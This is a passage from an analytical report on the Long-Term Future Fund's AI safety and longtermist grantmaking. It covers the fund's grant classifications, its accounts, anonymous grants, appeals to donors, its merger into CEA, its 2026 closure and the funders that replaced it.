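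Some of the classifications are debatable. The fund gave Skyler Crossman $140,000 to coordinate rationality meetups around the world and Logan Strohl $80,000 to develop materials on a method of investigation. Both grants are listed here under other subjects, although Strohl's description mentions AI alignment as a problem that might benefit. Counting both as indirect work on AI would bring the broad share to 92%. The descriptions also give little detail. Applicants wrote most of them, and one $40,000 grant is described only as "Project support".

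Biosecurity received 3% of the money through eight grants, and a single anonymous grant of $127,000 made up most of that. In the nine borderline applications from late 2024, biosecurity accounted for about a quarter of the money. That list could easily have misled a donor who hoped to support biosecurity through the LTFF.

The share for AI was lower in early 2024 than in 2023. Although the drop fits the managers' account of how the shortage had narrowed their focus, three grants explain most of it: one to Crossman, one to Strohl, and one of $127,000 for biosecurity.

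A reader asked why so few of the grants were for AI policy, governance or advocacy. One of the managers replied that the fund received few applications for such work. This didn't seem like a problem, because policy organisations could already employ many junior people who would otherwise need a grant. The manager also said the fund's association with effective altruism made it hard to publicise its policy grants, so the 4% for governance is probably too low. If every unreported grant was for governance, the share would rise to 13%, which is still small given that the fund's managers described themselves as very excited about the area.

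The LTFF provided a small share of AI safety funding in 2024. Its $4 million was less than 4% of the estimated $111 million from all funders. The outside estimate includes $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of the LTFF's $4 million came from Open Philanthropy through the match, so independent donors contributed less than the full amount.

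The LTFF's grants were much smaller, though. The median grant in the payout report is $30,000, compared with $100,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants and $257,000 for Open Philanthropy's, according to the same estimate. The LTFF could therefore matter a great deal to people starting out in the field while having little effect on the field's total funding.

### The charity accounts and the fund's income

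The audited accounts of the charities that housed EA Funds are only a limited check on these figures. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*, the British charity received £4.27 million for EA Funds' grantmaking that year and spent £4.62 million. Both amounts combine all four funds and omit the American charity.

The omission is large, because much of the LTFF's money must have gone through the American charity. The LTFF's payments in the eleven-month report were worth about £4.3 million, nearly as much as the British charity spent for all four funds. But the British charity's spending included £2.05 million for Nutrition International, a grantee of the Global Health and Development Fund, and the other two funds also had grants to pay.

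The British accounts also exaggerate how far EA Funds shrank. A year earlier, the charity had recorded £12.3 million of income and £17.5 million of spending for the four funds. But Effective Ventures had begun to separately record donations made through Giving What We Can's website, some of which had probably been counted under EA Funds before. Combined income from the two fell by 16%, from £15.2 million to £12.7 million, compared with 65% for EA Funds alone.

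For the following year, which includes the second half of 2024, Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* gives income of £1.67 million and spending of £2.58 million for EA Funds' grantmaking. This looks like another steep fall, but after Giving What We Can left the charity in August 2024, donations through its website may have reached the funds by another route. The charity also subtracted some of its central costs from its projects' income before reporting it.

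One entry concerns the LTFF alone. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then housed by the same charity, returned £166,235 from an LTFF grant meant to cover an employee for two years. The amount granted can therefore differ from the amount grantees spend.

The American side gives a better clue to the fund's income. Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $4,842,545 from Good Ventures in 2024 for the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund together. This is almost exactly what the two funds had earned from the match by late December 2023, so $3.5 million of it was probably the LTFF's. If so, the funder that the LTFF was separating from provided its largest known receipt in 2024.

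Much less is known about the other donors. The accounts do not break down the LTFF's donations by size, but they record which donors EA Funds hoped to attract. In the year to June 2024, it wanted more small donors, as well as people who could give between $80,000 and $5 million a year. For the year to June 2026, Effective Ventures reported a focus on donors giving $1,000 to $50,000 a year. Thirty gifts of $1,000 would pay for one median LTFF grant.

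### What donors could check

Grantees could ask the fund to withhold their names or to leave their grants out of its public reports. For the eleven-month report, 25 grantees who had received a total of $790,251 asked to have their names withheld, and 13 who had received a total of $529,819 asked to have their grants left out. Together they received 27% of the grants and a quarter of the money.

When a grant was anonymous, donors could usually still see its amount and purpose, and so judge whether the project sounded worthwhile. They could not judge the applicant, although the managers gave great weight to applicants' ability and suitability. The largest grant in the table, $275,000 for an interpretability platform, was anonymous. A few anonymous entries also give only a vague purpose, such as $5,000 for "research expenses".

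The report lists 25 anonymous grants, which matches the stated number, but they total $1,008,613, about $218,000 more than the stated amount. The fund may have paid some of them in instalments, so that grantees had not yet received the full amounts listed.

Zhang described one of these grants at length to make them less mysterious. An anonymous researcher received $17,000 to study the security of new biotechnologies, find weaknesses and propose solutions. The researcher had first applied for a full year's stipend, then found most of the money elsewhere and asked the LTFF only for the rest. Zhang consulted an academic in the field, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both were positive, and Zhang thought this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least among the top three.

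Secrecy makes sense here because publishing details of a biological vulnerability could help someone exploit it. But Zhang had relied on the two advisers more than was comfortable and saw real risks even if the researcher did the work well. Donors had to trust both Zhang and the advisers, whom they couldn't identify.

Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants over the previous year. The fund had meant them for sensitive personal circumstances and, less often, for dangerous information. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity just because having a publicly known funder was annoying. This was understandable individually, but it left everyone else less well informed. Another manager disagreed with Zhang's change of view. Zhang also estimated that anonymous grants made up about 10% of the total, but the report's own count was 18%.

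Even for named grantees, donors could learn little about results. Zhang and colleagues wrote up seven grants at length, 5% of the total, and described outcomes for three:

- Gabriel Mukobi, who received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, produced several publications and won places on four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. He also finished early and did not need the full amount.
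- Joshua Clymer's $1,500 helped to produce a published benchmark. The experiments found that reward models, which score other models' answers during training, do not automatically learn to judge whether an answer follows instructions.
- Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had released two preprints, but Zhang believed that no conference or journal had yet published either.

These are reasonable early signs for small grants, and the third is a useful admission that a project had not yet met its aim. But they are far from showing that the grants reduced existential risk.

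A forum user who compared several funds complained that the LTFF explained its reasons for only a tiny minority of grants and hardly ever evaluated them afterwards, though the user accepted that the fund needn't follow up every grant. The complaint is fair, but the user's measure of transparency, words published per $1,000 granted, is a poor one. Clymer's $1,500 grant scores 8 because the database describes it in 12 words, while Miles's $121,575 grant scores 0.16 because its database entry has 20 words, even though Miles received one of the fullest write-ups in the payout report.

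More detail about the few highlighted grants would not have solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues warned that these were probably unrepresentative of the average grant, and certainly of the marginal one. Donors would have learned more if the managers had picked ten or fifteen grants at random and reported a year later how they had turned out.

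## Asking donors again at the end of 2024, and what followed

In late 2024, Zhang published *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* for the Effective Altruism Forum's Marginal Funding Week (Linch, 2024). It argued that the fund did several necessary jobs and that nobody else did all of them. Like the fund's previous appeal to donors, it did not rely on results.

### The argument for keeping the fund

Zhang wrote that somebody has to assess and pay for early technical research by people outside the major institutions, and help talented people move into work on existential risk. Somebody should also support safety researchers who aren't paid by an AI company, and back new or odd projects before there is any consensus about them. No other organisation did all of this at scale, Zhang argued, so donors should fund the LTFF until others took over.

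The claim about other organisations needed the most evidence. Schmidt Futures had a new programme for AI safety research, but it excluded catastrophic risks. OpenAI and the British government's AI safety institute had offered grants, but schemes like these were often short-lived and had high minimums. Manifund made every application public, which didn't suit people with private circumstances, and it couldn't guarantee that a funder would assess a particular project. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were usually in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Zhang thought it funded little technical work compared with its other grants on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, later conceded that this was too slow, and set out to give at least $40 million more within a few months.

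Zhang did not cover the Survival and Flourishing Fund or some of the European funders, being less familiar with them. That is a large omission from an argument that depends on nobody else doing the work, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave far more to AI safety in 2024 than the LTFF did.

The case for independent researchers was about incentives. AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety research, and researchers who hope to work at one may hesitate to criticise it. Many big funders have investments in AI companies or friends who lead such companies. Zhang did not think the LTFF came close to balancing this influence, but thought that having one funder try was much better than having none.

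Zhang estimated that doing these jobs properly would cost well over $1 million a year. At a typical stipend of about $100,000, $1 million pays for ten person-years of work. Zhang split the money roughly in half between newcomers and established researchers, which would support 5 to 10 people in training and 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers. Those ranges imply $50,000 to $100,000 for each newcomer and $100,000 to $250,000 for each researcher. Zhang treated $1 million as a minimum because this split leaves nothing for new programmes or for causes other than AI.

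This estimate covers only cost. Zhang did not estimate how much a person-year of work reduces existential risk, or how many of these people would have done the same work with other funding. The post does mention that $1 million could instead buy 200,000 to 250,000 bednets against malaria, so each person-year would have to do more good than 20,000 to 25,000 nets to be the better use of the money.

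The argument is also about whether a fund spending $1 million a year is far better than no fund. It may show that, but donors were deciding whether to give more to the LTFF, which was already spending several times as much. Zhang acknowledged that the post was not a complete case and referred donors to the fund's lists of marginal grants.

### Objections from readers

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the LTFF was his default choice when he couldn't find a great specific opportunity. But he questioned why it should pay for career changes, including those of people leaving MATS, when Open Philanthropy made grants for the same purpose. He thought the LTFF should ideally leave most of these grants to Open Philanthropy and look for work that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund, or where the LTFF had another advantage, such as speed.

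Zhang's post had already moved partway towards this. The fund expected to support fewer beginners, who could now take courses from BlueDot Impact or find a mentor through MATS, and more people who were mid-career or already trained. MATS graduates were Zhang's main example of the trained group, since more than two-thirds of each cohort usually applied to the fund. This does not fully answer Nanda, because Open Philanthropy also funded MATS and could presumably have paid for its graduates' next six months as well.

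Jason, a regular commenter, asked why donors couldn't choose among the jobs. A donor who cared mainly about independent researchers had to accept the managers' division of the money, and might prefer to give elsewhere. Zhang replied that most donors, including the fairly large ones, seemed to want to defer. Restricted gifts might also change little. If the managers plan to spend $1 million on independent researchers and $3 million on everything else, and a donor gives $200,000 for independent researchers only, the managers can move $200,000 of unrestricted money to other work and still spend $1 million on independent researchers. The restriction has an effect only once restricted gifts exceed what the managers would have spent on that work anyway. Jason had raised this difficulty himself, and Zhang didn't consider it decisive.

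Other readers wondered how the LTFF differed from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which had grown out of it. Zhang described the ARM Fund as something to recommend to a friend in the technology industry who worried about AI but had no interest in effective altruism or longtermism, and said it would put somewhat less weight on the distinction between a catastrophe and extinction. Parikh said the main difference so far was in how the two funds found projects. The ARM Fund sought them out, for example to build the field of information security for AI, while the LTFF mostly waited for applications and decided more democratically.

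That example complicates Zhang's case, because Zhang had named Parikh's work on information security as something the LTFF could expand with more money, and Parikh now gave it as an example of what the other fund did. There was a real gap to fill, as Open Philanthropy admitted that nobody on its staff had been clearly responsible for the subject in recent years. But a donor who wanted to help couldn't easily tell which fund to choose. Parikh expected, but didn't promise, that the two staffs would become much more distinct within months, and was still running both in August 2026.

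### Work that Good Ventures stopped funding

Zhang's argument about unusual projects had become stronger in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas and, by default, enter no new ones for the time being. Those areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures made the decision rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and hoped other donors would fund the areas it left.

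It did not list the areas. In the forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, a commenter named the ones they knew of: wild animals, invertebrates, gene editing and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that every additional area took some of his attention as well as money, and that he found giving this attention hardest to justify where he lacked conviction. He also worried that work on digital minds encouraged people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, though he later withdrew part of that comment because readers had misunderstood it.

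In November a reader asked Zhang for examples of grants that the LTFF would make and Open Philanthropy would avoid because of the publicity. Habryka answered with a list, and called its entries guesses:

- the prediction market company Manifold Markets
- work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom similar to that of his former institute at Oxford
- a right-leaning think tank on AI
- community-building among rationalists, the movement around LessWrong
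- research on digital sentience
- programmes for secondary-school students, such as Atlas
- campaigns to pause or stop AI development
- copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction popular among rationalists, for promising readers

Habryka's best guess was that none of these could still get money from Good Ventures. Another commenter broadly agreed, but noted that Open Philanthropy had funded Atlas before and still supported a different programme that worked with secondary-school students. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy's priorities had changed drastically in the last year or two.

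Other sources support only some of the list. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, someone at Rethink Priorities reported a significant loss of funding for digital sentience, though the estimate was speculative. Another contributor to the thread wrote that, according to Habryka, Lightcone had lost its funding too. This fits the entry on rationalists, but it also means that Habryka had a grievance. Open Philanthropy's own account of 2024 neither confirms nor contradicts any entry, but it supports the premise behind the list. In it, Open Philanthropy describes donors with "different preferences and limitations" and says that its grants no longer reflect only what its leaders would recommend.

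The list also describes what the LTFF would consider funding, not necessarily what it funded. The $140,000 for rationality meetups is clearly a grant of this kind, but it came before Good Ventures' announcement.

### Slow replies and a return to grant rounds

Nanda had suggested that speed might be one of the fund's advantages, but it was often slow. Bergal had written in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund couldn't reliably answer urgent applications in time, after the number of grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023.

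Complaints became public in March 2024. A psychotherapist who had paused work with new clients in the hope of a grant from the sister Infrastructure Fund described missed deadlines and a wait of almost five months. Other applicants reported similar treatment, including an LTFF applicant who had waited four months. Parikh apologised, and calculated that people who had applied to any of the EA Funds in the previous 90 days had waited 25 days on average. That sample could not include anyone who had waited longer than 90 days.

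Zhang admitted in the late-2024 appeal that response times varied and that being a grantee could be quite a poor experience. The same post listed year-round applications among the fund's strengths, in contrast to funders that opened only periodically. Within weeks, the fund moved closer to periodic funding. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (Linch, calebp and Habryka, 2024), published on 20 December, the managers said they would now assess most applications together. People could still apply at any time, but applications received after 15 February would go into the next round. The fund promised answers by 31 March and most payments by 30 April. Urgent applications could be assessed faster but had to meet a substantially higher standard.

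The managers hoped that rounds would give applicants predictable dates and let the fund reset its bar as the market changed, but decisions would take longer. Someone who applied on the day of the announcement could expect to wait up to 101 days, compared with a median of about a month under the 2023 system. People already in the queue faced even longer waits, because the fund planned to defer most of its promising applications to the new round.

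Another obstacle was that, for much of the application period, the LTFF couldn't make grants that ran past 31 August 2025, according to the application form. With payments due in April, that left four or five months for a project, too short for many of the fund's usual stipends. On 11 February, four days before the deadline, Parikh announced that the fund had just lifted the limit, but an applicant still saw it on the form three days later. Parikh did not explain the limit in the announcement. The most likely cause is the planned departure from Effective Ventures, which was winding down and may not have wanted to be responsible for grants that outlasted it.

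The fund kept its application deadline, though *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025), posted the day before, said the fund would probably accept applications a few days late. The fund seems never to have reported whether it met its dates for decisions and payments, which mattered more to applicants. It expected to hold the next round "probably sometime next quarter", which would have been around the time of a merger.

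### From merger to closure

In spring 2025 Caleb Parikh, Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie announced that EA Funds would merge into the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports the effective altruism community, and leave Effective Ventures as part of it. Robinson was CEA's chief executive and Howie its chief of staff. They aimed to complete the merger on 1 July. They thought EA Funds was more likely to survive inside CEA than on its own, because running a grantmaking charity in several countries is very difficult. EA Funds and CEA had already been a single project from 2017 to 2020.

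The merger brought further delay. Nobody would process new grant recommendations in June or July, and anyone who applied after 9 May would wait until at least August. The merger also went against the 2023 separation's aim of more independent funders. Parikh and colleagues recognised that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money from a fund that CEA ran. Open Philanthropy would keep paying EA Funds' running costs, now through its support for CEA.

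EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure on 11 August 2026. The forum's page on the *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the same date for Parikh's closing post and the launch of the LTFF's successor. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the LTFF no longer accepts applications or donations. It planned to grant its remaining money in a final round later in the year.

Parikh gave several reasons for closing the fund in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others had funded AI safety when the LTFF began, but by 2026 other grantmakers ran large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building. The managers also had better uses for their time. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders choose grants together. Parikh doubted that the field's greatest need was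 more hours spent evaluating applications. He also thought that people who make grants full-time rarely learn enough about a subject to spot important ideas that others overlook.

The remaining reason was legal and reputational risk. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to politics. These grants took disproportionate time and exposed CEA to disproportionate risk, and Parikh had begun to avoid considering some of them. Zhang had told donors in 2024 that the LTFF could accept bad publicity that others couldn't, but this was less true once the fund was part of a larger charity with its own reputation to protect.

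Parikh chose to close the fund instead of handing it to new managers because its record reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team under the old name would have inherited a reputation it hadn't earned. The decision followed a commitment made at the merger to consider renaming any fund whose staff changed substantially.

### Dividing the remaining money

Of the roughly $3.7 million left, Parikh assigned about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and $0.9 million to start the new fund. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) listed about $2 million from the LTFF in the platform's first round, which suggests that around $0.8 million remained for grants made the old way.

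On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and how much to rely on them. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka and Parikh were both evaluators, so LTFF managers kept some influence over the money. Habryka also ran the platform that received it. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, about $100,000 on $2 million, but a commenter was more concerned that in such a small field, evaluators would inevitably recommend grants to friends and former colleagues.

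The LTFF's money could also have helped Habryka secure $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn had offered the platform that amount on condition that other funders provided the same. But other funders pledged about $12.3 million without the LTFF, so the platform didn't need the fund's contribution to meet the condition. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the first round's grants are decided.

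EA Funds took a different approach to staffing the Transformative AI Fund. It hired a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and advertised for a second grantmaker. It credited a similar change with the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund. Parikh agreed that small grants inside CEA need dedicated staff, so the disagreement is mainly about whether such staff can also find the most original projects.

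The new fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and will support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. It has promised quarterly reports that include private grants in the totals. It declined to commit to reply times until it could meet them. Its seed money of about $1 million is roughly what Zhang had considered the bare minimum for the LTFF's work.

### Which replacements arrived

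Zhang had hoped that other organisations would take over the fund's work, but doubted that this would happen soon and especially doubted that they would take over all of it at once. Proposed replacements had tended to fail early or end up narrower than planned. In January 2022 there was serious talk of closing the LTFF, and it was still operating nearly three years later.

For technical research and career changes, this now looks too pessimistic. An outside estimate from mid-2026 puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million, compared with perhaps $3 million from the LTFF. Small grantmaking grew too. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, and BlueDot Impact began making small grants in 2026. Unusual projects can also seek funding from Lightcone Commons, which accepts individuals, companies and political advocacy groups and doesn't let any funder veto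 another's grant. Moskovitz pledged about $5 million to it, which was surprising after Good Ventures' retreat and Habryka's complaints about that retreat.

Governments have done less than Zhang hoped, though Zhang's three-to-five-year timeframe is not over. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a coalition that has raised £27 million for alignment research and chosen its first 60 grantees. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the money, about a fifth, so the programme is only partly a counterweight to the AI companies.

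Small donors have lost more than they have gained. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a new scope, and that it will assess the new fund in early 2027. The other fund it relied on in this area, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, is also closing. According to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $700 each. Lightcone Commons, by contrast, is meant for people who give at least $100,000 a year.

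Of Zhang's doubts, the one about independence from the AI companies has held up best. Parikh reported great interest in spending billions of dollars donated by those companies' employees. Manifund's founder asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) what would happen to the field if the companies' value collapsed, and suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes were heavily tied to AI too. A researcher who wants to criticise an AI company has many more places to apply than in 2024, but if Chen is right, the money at most of them depends on the industry doing well.
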